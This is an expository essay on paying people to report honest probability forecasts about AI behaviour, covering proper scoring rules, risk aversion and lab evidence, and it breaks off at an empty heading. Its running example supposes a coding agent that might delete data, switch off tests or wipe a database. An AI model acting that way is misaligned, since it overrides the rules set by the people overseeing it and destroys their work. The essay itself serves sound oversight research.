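# Incentive-compatible elicitation of human forecasts about AI behaviour

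## What a forecast of AI behaviour is, and why people may misreport it

Belief elicitation means getting people to state what they believe, usually as a probability. Weather forecasters, psychologists and economists have all worked on it. Much of the economists' work has gone into bets and payment formulas that give people a reason to answer honestly. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, trace the idea to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 proposed measuring a person's probabilities by offering bets at varying odds. Economists call a payment incentive-compatible if a person does best by reporting their true belief, given stated assumptions about their preferences.

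People who build, study and oversee AI systems ask others how likely a system is to succeed, fail, refuse or misbehave, and they act on the answers. Each answer is a forecast, which is a probability or other number that someone gives for an AI system's behaviour before anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose a software company is deciding whether to use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision. The agent has a task and a few rules, such as not deleting data or switching off the tests. The company asks a reviewer, an engineer who knows the code, how likely the agent is to finish the task without breaking a rule, and will use the agent if the number is high enough. The reviewer says 80%. That may be what the reviewer thinks, or it may be a hurried guess or the number a manager hoped to hear, and the company cannot tell which from the number alone.

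### What people predict

The reviewer's question is about one run of one task, with a yes-or-no outcome, so the belief about it is a single probability. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied beliefs of roughly this sort. They collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from seeing a language model get something right or wrong to where else it might succeed, across 79 tasks from two standard test collections.

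Other predictions concern a choice that the system makes. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment in which each player picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Players who reason the game through fully pick zero. People picked zero more often against language models than against other people. Eleven participants who did so later explained why. Six pointed to the models' ability to reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate, since everyone splits the prize if they all pick zero. Both groups picked the same number, but their predictions about the same model might well differ in another game. Schotter and Trevino (2013) make the general point in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* that a choice depends on both preferences and beliefs, so choices alone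 often cannot reveal either, and the experimenter has to ask for the belief.

Developers often care more about how much of a behaviour to expect over many runs than about any single run. The closest example is *Neural Transparency* (2025), in which participants predicted how strongly a model would show various traits under different system prompts, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's character. Their predictions correlated positively with the measured levels for all fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse, but participants tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones such as sycophancy.

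Asking about rates is harder than it looks because a belief about a frequency is an entire distribution, as Healy points out in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, an online guide for experimenters. A forecaster sees some chance that the agent behaves in 20 runs out of 20, some chance of 19, and so on. Two reviewers might both give an 80% chance that a single run will be clean. One thinks that every run carries the same independent 20% risk of a breach. The other is 80% sure that the agent will never break a rule on this task, and otherwise expects a breach every time. If asked for the most likely number of clean runs in 20, the first would honestly answer 16 and the second 20.

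Healy recommends asking about one random case because it is simpler, and notes that people's answers to the two questions are not related as the binomial formula requires. Schlag and colleagues lean towards asking about frequencies, since people seem to understand them more easily. A company planning to run the agent thousands of times would want to know which of the two reviewers it was dealing with, and it could not find out from the single-run question.

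The last type of forecast is about dates. It gives the year in which some system will first be able to do a given thing, or the probability that this happens by a given year. The outcome may be years away. Schotter and Trevino say this is partly why survey researchers, who often ask about such events, typically use no payment formula.

### Truthful, accurate, calibrated, comparable

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's own judgement, match what then happened, or benefit the people who act on it. People who collect forecasts about AI often confuse the first two.

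A report is truthful if it equals the forecaster's belief, whatever the agent goes on to do. Schlag and colleagues write that "truth plays no role", because the experimenter wants to learn the belief. Healy (2026), in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, defines belief through a choice. A person believes the agent has an 80% chance of finishing cleanly if they are indifferent between receiving $10 if it does and having an 80% chance of receiving $10.

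Accuracy is how close a forecast is to the outcome. If a reviewer gives an 80% chance of a clean run and the agent then wipes a database, the forecast was inaccurate, though it may have been honest and even sensible. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. When a calibrated reviewer gives runs an 80% chance of being clean, about 80% of them are. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If the agent finishes nine tasks in ten cleanly, a reviewer who says 90% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell the company which tasks to worry about.

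Forecasts are comparable when equal beliefs produce equal reports, whoever collects them. Probability words do not meet this standard, because different people attach substantially different numbers to the same word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) starts from this finding and uses a compilation of 20 studies of it as a human benchmark. Numbers have a fixed scale, but they do not ensure comparability either.

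Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, asked people how likely they were to rank first in a randomly composed group of four. Some divided their probability between ranking first and not ranking first, and on average they gave themselves a 38% chance of ranking first. Others divided it among all four ranks and gave themselves 22%. Both groups were paid the same way. In Zihlmann's model, a report mixes the person's belief with a default that spreads probability evenly over the available answers, 50% each for two and 25% each for four. The two averages imply a weight of 0.64 on the default (the 16-point gap in reports divided by the 25-point gap in defaults) and an average belief of about 17%. The 17% estimate assumes that the weight is the same in both formats, but the gap between 22% and 38% does not depend on the model. So a company that asks reviewers whether an agent will finish cleanly,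 yes or no, should not expect the same average as one that asks for four probabilities (finished or not, with or without a breach), even if the reviewers are equally honest.

Under certain assumptions, payment can get people to report their forecasts truthfully, and it may get them to think harder, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. A reviewer who has never seen the agent at work can honestly forecast 50% and be paid without giving anyone useful information. The payment may also be too small to make it worth the reviewer's effort to find out more, a problem that *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) treats separately from honesty.

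The extra thinking is not always welcome. In a footnote to *Experimental methods*, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) relay a reviewer's question about whether the experimenter wants the most accurate report or the belief the person actually held. A company making a decision about the agent wants its engineer to read the logs. But a researcher studying why the engineer approved last week's run needs to know what the engineer believed then, and a payment that sends the engineer back to the logs would spoil that measurement.

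### Risk aversion in one small gamble

Suppose the reviewer does believe the agent has an 80% chance of finishing cleanly, and the company offers a choice between $75 for certain and a bet that pays $100 if the agent finishes cleanly and nothing if it doesn't. The bet's expected value is the sum of each payoff times its probability: 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $0 = $80. A risk-neutral person, meaning someone who cares only about the average payoff, takes the bet.

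Most theories of choice allow for people who don't simply maximise their average payoff. In expected utility theory, a person converts each amount of money into a utility, a number for how much it is worth to them, and averages the utilities. Suppose the reviewer's utility is the square root of the amount. Then $75 is worth about 8.66 and $100 is worth 10, so the bet, an 80% chance of $100, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. This reviewer takes the $75, and would give up the bet for any sure sum above $64. Someone who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff is risk-averse.

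The company sees only that the reviewer turned the bet down. If it assumes risk neutrality, it will wrongly conclude that the reviewer's belief is below 75%. A reviewer with square-root utility takes the bet only if their belief is above about 87%. Healy uses the same $75 and $100 to show how risk attitudes hide a belief. Schotter and Trevino describe the problem as having two unknowns, the probability and the utility function, but only one observed outcome on which to base the payment.

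Risk aversion can also distort reports when people are paid for stated probabilities. Holt (2026) observes in *Belief elicitation and learning* that under the quadratic scoring rule, the formula experimenters use most, a person can remove all the risk by giving each outcome the same probability. A risk-averse reviewer who believes the probability is 80% therefore has a reason to report something closer to 50%.

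### Other reasons to misreport

A reviewer at the end of a long queue may just type a round number. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Massoni and co-authors in which a fair number of unpaid participants left their confidence at the on-screen default of 75%. Schlag and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which half the participants said they would have reported different beliefs without payment, often because another answer was easier.

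A reviewer may also misreport because of what they stand to gain or lose. An engineer who wants the agent's help has a reason to round the forecast up, and one who would have to clean up after a failure has a reason to round it down. The standard theory, as Schlag and colleagues set it out, assumes that the outcome does not depend on the report. Here it does, because the company shelves the agent after a low forecast, so the run never takes place and there is no outcome on which to base a payment. Even when the run goes ahead, a reviewer with a financial stake in the result may shade the forecast as a kind of insurance, which economists call hedging.

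Payment can also distort the decision instead of the report. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, ask when an experimenter can pay for a belief about a person's choice without distorting the choice. If the reviewer must approve or reject the agent's work, and then earns money for predicting whether that decision was right, the reviewer may earn the money more reliably by choosing the decision whose correctness is easier to predict.

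People may also misreport a forecast because they care how they look. Healy gives the example of a salesperson who wants to appear more confident than they are, and a reviewer who argued for buying the agent is in a similar position. Loyalty to the colleagues who built it would have the same effect. Charness and colleagues add that people may distort a stated belief to protect their self-image or to justify something they have already done. It is hard to say how often this happens. Schlag and colleagues found no direct evidence that people use stated beliefs to justify selfish behaviour, but they take the possibility seriously because participants so often try to please the experimenter. However, Healy cites experiments suggesting that people dislike lying, in which case many would report honestly without an incentive.

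The remaining reason is misunderstanding, which involves no motive. To "finish the task without breaking a rule", an agent must both finish and keep the rules. A reviewer who thinks the agent has a 90% chance of finishing, and a 90% chance of having kept the rules if it does finish, should say 81%. A reviewer with the same beliefs who considers only the part about rules will say 90%, which is an honest answer to a different question. The wording also leaves unclear whether a breach counts if the agent undoes it, and whether the agent gets a second attempt. Two reviewers who interpret these points differently will give different forecasts even if they believe the same things about the agent. People may also misread the scale. Schlag and colleagues cite evidence that people cannot in general convert between probabilities, percentages and frequencies.

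### Induced beliefs

To test whether a payment method yields truthful reports, an experimenter would ideally compare each report with the participant's actual belief, but nobody can observe that belief. Experimenters usually get around this by inducing a belief. For example, they show a participant a bag with 30 black chips and 70 white ones and ask for the probability of drawing a black chip. The participant presumably believes it is 30%. If the participant reports 40%, something other than the belief has affected the report, and the experimenters can change the payment to see whether the gap closes.

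Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that direct induction has limits. When participants are asked for a probability, they only have to repeat the number they were given. To avoid this, some experimenters make participants calculate the answer. They describe two cages with different mixtures of balls, draw a few balls from one, and ask which cage it was. But then an error may come from bad arithmetic as easily as from misreporting. It is also unclear whether people treat a known chance, such as a draw from a bag, as they treat their own uncertainty about what somebody else will do. Schlag and colleagues still consider direct induction the least problematic benchmark, and think a good method must pass it, though passing may not be enough.

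No such check exists for the reviewer, because nobody knows the agent's true chance of a clean finish. The company could run the agent a thousand times and learn the rate quite precisely, but it still wouldn't know what the reviewer had believed. Suppose the rate is 60%. The reviewer's 80% could be honest optimism, or the reviewer could have believed 90% and moved the report towards 50% out of caution, which would have made the forecast more accurate. Schlag and colleagues warn that overconfidence and risk aversion can offset each other in this way, so a method that distorts reports can look better than a faithful one when both are judged only by outcomes. Evidence that a method works on people's forecasts of AI must therefore come partly from experiments with bags and urns, where people can be told the true chance.

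### Whether to pay at all

Economists disagree about whether payment is worthwhile. Schlag and colleagues report that theorists tend to think it essential, while many experimenters are satisfied with relying on people's own motivation to answer properly. They suggest that asking without payment may be best when people are not tired, have no clear reason to misreport and face a simple question, and when payment would encourage hedging. They advise paying when the task is complex or tedious and careless answers would do damage.

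Schotter and Trevino find the evidence on payment formulas mixed, but they are fairly confident that stated beliefs are meaningful, because people usually act on the beliefs they report in most of the games reviewed. As a drawback of payment, they cite an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which asking people for their beliefs changed how they played when the answers were paid for, but barely did when they were not.

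Charness and colleagues are the most sceptical of the three about the methods in common use. They know of only two studies with credible statistics in which a complex payment worked better than simply asking, and they suspect this is because participants cannot see why honesty pays under complex schemes. They do not reject payment altogether, since unpaid answers have the faults one would expect. They conjecture that simple payments, such as a fixed prize for guessing exactly how many people out of ten will make a certain choice, would work better than complex payments or none. Hardly anyone had tested this when they wrote. 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a later online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, whose results also suggest that methods with better theory do not always yield better data.

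The advice from Schlag and colleagues gives reasons both for and against paying the reviewer. The work is tedious and the reviewer has reasons to misreport, which favours paying, but the reviewer also has a stake in the outcome, so payment invites hedging. The size of the payment matters too. Under the quadratic scoring rule with at most $10 to win, a risk-neutral reviewer who believes 80% but reports 95% earns about 23 cents less on average than by reporting honestly. Even a modest bonus for getting the agent into use would outweigh that loss.

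## Proper scoring rules, 1950 to 1971

The quadratic scoring rule began as a way of grading weather forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that a grading formula can tempt forecasters into "playing the system", because it is often easier to predict a forecast's effect on the grade than to predict the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for probability forecasts that would remove this temptation. Each forecast's score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave the outcome and 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't. These scores are then averaged over all the forecasts. A perfect record scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time scores 2, the worst possible score.

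In Brier's example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had some skill at telling wet periods from dry ones. Brier thought that anyone who tried to beat the score by forecasting only zeros and ones would soon find that this didn't work. Some of the Bureau's forecasters disliked the results at first, partly because they discovered how rarely they could predict rain with confidence. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only half the times they had put the chance at 80% or more.

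### The quadratic rule and its flat payoff

Economists usually halve Brier's score when there are two outcomes, and subtract it from a fixed prize. Suppose the reviewer believes that the agent will finish cleanly with probability p, and reports q. Measured as a fraction of the largest possible prize, the payment is 1 − (1 − q)² if the agent finishes cleanly and 1 − q² if it doesn't. The reviewer's expected payment is therefore

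p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²).

Multiplying this out gives 1 − p + 2pq − q². Adding and subtracting p² turns it into

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The reviewer controls only the last term. It is zero when q equals p, and any other report lowers the average payment by (q − p)². A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected payment than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this condition, in 1956. The proof assumes that the reviewer cares only about the average payment, which is not true of risk-averse people.

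Small misreports cost little because the expected cost grows with the square of the misreport. With a top prize of $10, a reviewer who believes 80% expects $8.40 from an honest report. Misreporting by five points costs an average of 2.5 cents, by ten points 10 cents, and by twenty points 40 cents. A reviewer who doesn't open the logs and says 50% gets $7.50 whatever happens, which is 90 cents less than the honest report earns on average.

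Schlag and colleagues describe an equivalent sale that makes it easier to see why. The reviewer buys small pieces of a bet that pays $1 if the agent finishes cleanly. The price of a full bet starts at zero and rises steadily, and the reviewer buys at a constant rate until they choose to stop. A reviewer who thinks a clean finish is 80% likely expects to gain on every piece bought below 80 cents and lose on every piece bought above it, so they should stop at 80 cents. But pieces bought at 79 or 81 cents are worth almost exactly what they cost, so a reviewer who stops slightly early or late can expect to lose very little by it.

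### Why a linear rule fails

A simpler formula would pay the reviewer in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened. With $10 at stake, a report of 60% would earn $6 if the agent finished cleanly and $4 if it didn't. This formula isn't proper, because a reviewer who believes the probability is 60% expects $5.20 from reporting 60% (0.6 × $6 + 0.4 × $4) but $6 from reporting 100% (0.6 × $10).

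Each point the reviewer adds to the report raises the payment by ten cents if the agent finishes cleanly and lowers it by ten cents if it doesn't. A reviewer who believes a clean finish is 60% likely gains two cents on average from each added point, so they should report 100%. Someone who believes exactly 50% earns the same on average from any report. The company therefore learns only which side of 50% the belief is on. Under the quadratic rule, each further point adds less to the payment for a clean run and takes more from the payment for a failed one, and the expected gain and loss are equal when the report matches the reviewer's belief.

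### Logarithmic and spherical rules, and rare misbehaviour

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic rule in 1952. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Experimenters add a constant so that people don't end up owing money. If someone believes an event has probability p and reports q, their expected score before the constant is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, so the expected score is highest when they report what they believe.

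The spherical rule came from psychology in 1964. It pays the probability reported for the actual outcome, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). If the belief is drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q), the expected payment is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. This is largest when the arrows point the same way, which again means that q equals p, so the rule is proper.

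When there are more than two outcomes, the logarithmic rule, unlike the other two, depends only on the probability given to what happened. Suppose two reviewers each give 70% to "finished, no breach", which then happens. One puts the remaining 30% on a single alternative, and the other spreads it evenly over three. Their logarithmic scores are the same, but on Brier's original score the one who spread it gets the better (lower) score, 0.12 against 0.18. Schlag and colleagues prove a version of an older result that the logarithmic rule, up to rescaling, is the only smooth proper rule with this property.

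The three rules differ most in how heavily they penalise a confident error. The table shows how far a reviewer's score falls below a perfect score when they give a breach a low probability and it happens. The rules use different units, so the values are comparable only within a column.

| Probability given to a breach that happened | Quadratic | Spherical | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 2.30 |
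| 1% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | infinite |

Under the quadratic and spherical rules, if the event happens, a reviewer who said 0.1% loses hardly more than one who said 1%. This matters for serious misbehaviour by AI systems, which developers hope is rare, because one wiped database in a hundred runs is a very different risk from one in a thousand.

Under the quadratic rule with a $10 prize, a reviewer who believes the chance of a breach is 1% but reports 0.1% loses less than a tenth of a cent on average, exactly as much as one who believes 50% but reports 50.9%. Under the logarithmic rule, the error near 1% costs about 87 times as much as the error near 50%, and under the spherical rule only about a third as much. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, when reports are close to the truth, the quadratic penalty depends on the absolute size of the error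 and the logarithmic penalty on its relative size.

They also point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, a reviewer who always says 0.1% will score better than one who always says 3% under the quadratic (Brier) rule, but worse under the logarithmic rule. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.

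The logarithmic rule is hard to use in practice because nobody can pay or collect an infinite penalty. Experimenters have to set a minimum report, and the rule is then no longer strictly proper for beliefs below that minimum. Schlag and colleagues also cite the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that someone who reports 0% faces the same infinite expected loss whether the true chance is one in a million or one in two, although the second mistake is far worse.

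For rare breaches, a logarithmic rule with a low floor still seems the better choice, but it gives forecasters little incentive unless the stakes are high. With a floor of 0.1% and a $10 range of payments, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% loses about two cents on average. That is 25 times the loss under the quadratic rule, but few people would do extra work to avoid it.

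### Savage's picture

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage published a description that covers every proper rule for a yes-or-no event. Healy presents it as a menu of bets. On a graph with the chance of a clean finish along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the average payment up the side, each bet is a straight line. The line starts on the left at the amount the bet pays if the agent fails and ends on the right at the amount it pays if the agent finishes cleanly.

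Suppose a risk-neutral reviewer can choose one of three bets: $100 if the agent finishes cleanly, $100 if it doesn't, or $75 either way. Plotted against the reviewer's belief that the agent will finish cleanly, the expected payoffs are a rising diagonal, a falling diagonal and a flat line at $75. The reviewer picks the bet with the highest expected payoff, which is the falling diagonal for beliefs below 25%, the flat line between 25% and 75%, and the rising diagonal above 75%. The choice therefore shows which of these ranges the belief is in.

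Adding a bet that pays $93.75 for a clean finish and $43.75 otherwise, and another with those amounts swapped, makes five ranges, which meet at 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. A reviewer who believes 80% would have taken the $100 bet on a clean finish, worth $80 on average, but now does better with the $93.75 bet, worth $83.75. If the menu had a bet for every possible percentage, the same reviewer would choose one that pays $96 for a clean finish and $36 otherwise, worth $84. Stating a probability under a scoring rule amounts to choosing a bet from a very long menu like this one. The quadratic rule with a $100 prize pays those same amounts, $96 or $36, for a report of 80%, and the bets in the first menu were its payments for reports of 100%, 0% and 50%.

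As the menu grows, the upper edge of all these lines becomes a smooth curve that sags from $100 at the ends to $75 in the middle, and each line is tangent to it. Savage showed that a rule is proper exactly when its bets are the tangents of a convex function, meaning a curve that never rises above the straight segment joining any two of its points. Under a proper rule, an honest reviewer always gets the highest line at their belief, and the upper edge of any set of straight lines is convex. Conversely, the tangents of a convex curve never rise above it, so the reviewer can't do better than the tangent at their own belief. A reviewer who believes p but reports q lowers their expected payment by the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at q. For the quadratic rule, that gap is (q − p)² times the prize.

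This gives a way to make new rules by drawing a convex curve and reading the payments for each report from the two ends of the tangent at that report. *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* (2015) derives both the quadratic and the spherical rule from convex functions. McCarthy had already found the characterization for events with finitely many outcomes, and Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, extended it using convex analysis.

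The picture also shows how the rules differ. The logarithmic rule's curve becomes vertical at 0% and 100%, so its tangents near the ends run down without limit, which gives the rule its unlimited penalties. The spherical rule's curve bends most in the middle, so the rule penalises errors there most. The linear rule's lines all cross at the centre of the graph, and their upper edge is a V formed by the lines for 0% and 100%, so no other report is ever the only best one.

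Bending the curve more would make the payoff less flat and misreports more costly, but the range of payments limits the total bending. The slope of the curve at any point is the difference between the two payments, so if all payments are between $0 and $10, the slope can go only from −10 to +10. The quadratic rule uses all the bending this allows and spreads it evenly. Any other proper rule with the same range must bend less somewhere, as Healy and Schlag and colleagues both show. A company that doesn't know what its reviewers believe can therefore strengthen the incentive everywhere only by paying more. If it expects beliefs of around 1%, it can choose a rule that bends more there. Healy adds a small practical advantage of the quadratic rule: if a form accepts only round numbers, such as multiples of ten, it is the only proper rule under which the best answer is always the allowed number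 nearest to the reviewer's belief.

### Means, medians, modes and variances

Many questions about AI systems, such as how many of the next 20 runs will be clean, have numerical answers. Ana and Ben, the two reviewers from the earlier example, both give a single run an 80% chance of being clean. Ana sees an independent risk in each run, while Ben expects a breach either never or every time.

If the company subtracts the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best report is the mean of the reviewer's belief, by the same algebra as before. Both Ana and Ben should say 16. If it subtracts the plain distance, the best report is the median, the number that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Ana should still say 16, but Ben should say 20. If it pays a prize for an exact guess, the best report is the mode, or most likely number, which is 16 for Ana and 20 for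 Ben. The payment rule therefore determines whether an honest Ben reports the mean, median or mode of his belief, even if the wording of the question stays the same.

The linear rule fails for a single run because it rewards forecasters for reporting the median outcome rather than their probability. If a clean run counts as 1 and a breach as 0, the rule subtracts the absolute difference between the report and the outcome. For anyone who thinks a clean run is more likely than not, the median outcome is 1, so they get the best expected score by reporting 1, even if they are not certain.

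A lopsided version of the plain-distance rule can elicit any other percentile. To find the number of breaches that a reviewer is 90% sure won't be exceeded, the company can pay 90 cents for each breach forecast and take back $1 for each breach by which the forecast turns out too high. The reviewer maximises expected pay by raising the forecast until there is a 90% chance that adding one more breach would make it too high. The resulting forecast is more useful than the mean to someone planning for a bad week.

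No payment based on one report and one outcome can elicit a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham proved in 2008 that, under some technical conditions, a strictly proper rule can elicit a quantity if and only if mixing any two beliefs that give the quantity the same value always produces a belief that gives it that value too. Mixing two beliefs means acting as if a coin toss decided which was right. The mean meets this condition, since mixing two beliefs with a mean of 16 always produces a belief with a mean of 16.

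No payment can ensure that a reviewer's best report is their true variance. A reviewer who is certain that all 20 runs will be clean has a variance of zero, and so does one who is certain that none will be. The payment would therefore have to make "zero" the best report both when the outcome is 20 and when it is 0. But then "zero" would also be the best report for a reviewer who thinks those two outcomes equally likely, and that reviewer's variance is 100.

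The usual way around this is to ask two questions, which *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) describes as indirect elicitation. One quadratic payment elicits the mean, and another elicits the mean of the squared outcome. The variance is the second minus the square of the first. It is 3.2 for Ana and 64 for Ben, so the company can now tell them apart.

The other way is to ask one question and pay on two independent outcomes, using half the squared difference between them. This works for draws from an urn, but not for two batches of runs by the same agent. Ben expects both batches to come out alike, whatever the result, so he would honestly report zero. The method would measure the run-to-run variation Ben expects, but not his doubt about what kind of agent it is.

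### Bonuses for landing close

Experimenters often choose a payment that is easier to explain, such as a bonus for any forecast within two runs of the right number. Healy shows that a fixed band like this elicits the interval of that width that the person thinks most likely to contain the outcome. If the person's belief has one symmetrical peak, like a bell curve, the centre of that interval is also the mean. Ben's mean is 16, but he expects either 20 clean runs or none, so a forecast of 16 would never win the bonus. Forecasts of 18, 19 and 20 would each have an 80% chance of winning it, so he has no reason to prefer one of them to another.

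An advantage of the bonus is that risk-averse people should answer it the same way as everyone else, because there is only one prize to win. But it is a mistake to average such answers and call the result an expected failure rate, and the error will be largest for systems that tend to fail almost always or almost never.

### The share of runs and the single run

"What share of runs will fail?" and "How likely is one random run to fail?" have the same honest answer if payment for the share question depends on squared distance, because the chance that a randomly chosen run fails equals the mean of the reviewer's belief about the share. Ana and Ben should then both say 20% to either question. People may not be that consistent, but the payments give them no reason to answer the two questions differently. If payment for the share question depends on plain distance, or includes a bonus for landing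 close, Ana still says 20% to that question but Ben says 0%. Two studies could then report very different expectations about the same agent simply because one paid for rates and the other for single runs.

For someone like Ana, the payment depends less on luck with the share question. With a $10 prize, an honest forecast about one run earns her $9.60 if the run is clean and $3.60 if it isn't. An honest forecast about the share of 20 runs earns her $9.92 on average, and usually close to that. A given misreport lowers her expected payment by the same amount under either question. The share question doesn't reduce the role of luck for Ben, because he expects all the runs to go the same way.

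Some researchers infer a single-run probability from the answer to a frequency question. Schlag and colleagues describe a method by Hurley and Shogren that pays a prize for guessing exactly how many of, say, 20 events will happen. From the guess, researchers can infer the forecaster's probability for each event to within five percentage points, assuming the forecaster sees the events as independent. Ana's answer of 16 clean runs implies a belief between 76% and 81%, which is right. Ben's answer of 20 implies at least 95%, but he believes 80%.

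### Testing the rules on people

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, tested whether the scoring rule affects what people report. Their 48 Princeton students first played a game in which two players each choose green or red, and one earns more if the colours match and the other if they differ. The students then watched a replay of seven pairs' choices from an earlier experiment and forecast one player's next choice, 35 times in all. A third of the students earned money under the linear rule, a third under the quadratic and a third under the logarithmic. The penalty under the logarithmic rule can be infinite, so all forecasts had to stay between 10% and 90%.

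In theory, students paid under the linear rule should have reported 10% or 90% unless they thought the colours equally likely, and the two proper rules should have produced the same forecasts.

| | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 50%, in points | 19.4 | 16.4 | 10.2 |
| Forecasts at 10% or 90% | 33.2% | 19.6% | 2.5% |
| Correlation with the players' choices | −0.085 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
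| Calibration slope (1 is perfect, 0 uninformed) | −0.17 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The linear rule did worst, as expected. When students paid under this rule gave green the maximum probability of 90%, the players chose green only 37% of the time. Under the quadratic rule, the figure was 51%, so even with a proper rule, the most confident forecasts were unreliable. The players chose each colour about half the time, which left little for anyone to predict.

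Most of the students under the linear rule did not move their forecasts to the limits, although doing so would usually have raised their expected score. They may not have worked out the best strategy. Healy's summary of an earlier experiment by Nelson and Bessler fits this explanation. Forecasts under a linear and a proper rule were similar in the early rounds and diverged later, as if people needed practice to find the best strategy.

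The gap between forecasts under the two proper rules, quadratic and logarithmic, is harder to explain. Palfrey and Wang doubt that risk aversion accounts for it and leave the cause open. Measured by average distance from 50%, this gap is also clearer than the one between the linear and quadratic rules, which is three points, less than its standard error, with 16 students per rule. A company that pays its reviewers under the quadratic rule should therefore be careful about comparing their forecasts with those of another company's reviewers paid under the logarithmic rule, even though honest reporting is the best strategy under both rules.

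## Risk aversion, lottery tickets and price lists, 1961 to 2016

Proper scoring rules reliably reward honesty only in risk-neutral people, but experiments consistently find that people are risk-averse on average, as Andersen, Fountain and colleagues note in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (2010). Statisticians and economists have tried correcting people's reports for risk aversion, paying people in chances of a prize, and replacing the scoring rule with a list of simple choices.

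### How risk aversion bends a report

Suppose the company pays the reviewer under the quadratic rule with a top prize of $100. The reviewer believes the agent has an 80% chance of finishing cleanly, values money by its square root, and has no other wealth. An honest report earns $96 if the agent finishes cleanly and $36 if it doesn't. A report of 74% earns $93.24 or $45.24. The lower report costs the reviewer 36 cents on average, but it narrows the gap between the two payments from $60 to $48. The reviewer's average utility rises from 9.04 to 9.07, so the reviewer is better off reporting 74% than the honest 80%.

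The general solution comes from setting the slope of expected utility to zero. If the reviewer believes p, reports q and has utility function u, the best report satisfies

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × u′(1 − q²)/u′(1 − (1 − q)²),

where u′ is the value of a little extra money. The left side is the odds the reviewer believes, and q/(1 − q) is the odds they report. For a risk-neutral person extra money is always worth the same, so the last fraction is 1 and the two odds are equal. A risk-averse person values extra money more when they have less. If they report more than 50%, they have less after a failed run, so the fraction is above 1 and the reported odds must be lower than the believed odds.

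A person with square-root utility who believes an event has an 80% chance does best to report 73.7%. The table gives this person's best reports for the chance that a run fails.

| Believed chance of failure | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% |

The shift in percentage points is largest for beliefs between about 10% and 20%, but for rare failures the ratio matters more. This reviewer would report a 0.1% risk as 0.8%, and the tenfold difference between beliefs of 0.1% and 1% would shrink to less than fivefold in the reports.

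A company that receives a forecast of 74% will think the reviewer doubts the agent more than they do. If it keeps records, it will find that 80% of the runs with a 74% forecast turn out clean, and it may put this down to a lack of confidence. It will also misjudge how people compare. A risk-neutral colleague who believes 76% will report 76% and seem more optimistic than the reviewer, even though the reviewer is the more optimistic of the two. A difference between two teams' forecasts could likewise come entirely from their attitudes to financial risk.

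Looking for reports of exactly 50% is a poor way to detect risk aversion. Schotter and Sopher played down risk aversion in a 2003 experiment because they saw no sign of people retreating to 50%. Andersen and colleagues, who cite the experiment, reply that only extreme risk aversion would drive people that far. The test would therefore miss smaller distortions, such as the reviewer's report of 74%.

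Risk aversion also changes how people respond to the linear rule. Someone with square-root utility who believes 60% should report 69%, whereas a risk-neutral person should report 100%. This may partly explain why most of Palfrey and Wang's students stayed away from the limits under that rule. Someone with logarithmic utility should report their true belief under the linear rule, because their expected utility equals the expected logarithmic score.

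Healy credits Savage with the simplest remedy, which is to keep the payments small. Over small sums, most utility curves are close to straight lines. If the reviewer with square-root utility also had $1,000 in savings and took it into account, the best report would be 79.6%. But people who act risk-averse over a few dollars do not seem to be counting their savings. If the same reviewer considers only the payment, the best report is 74% whether the top prize is $100 or 10 cents. With a top prize of 10 cents, a misreport of twenty points also costs less than half a cent on average.

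### Correcting the reports afterwards

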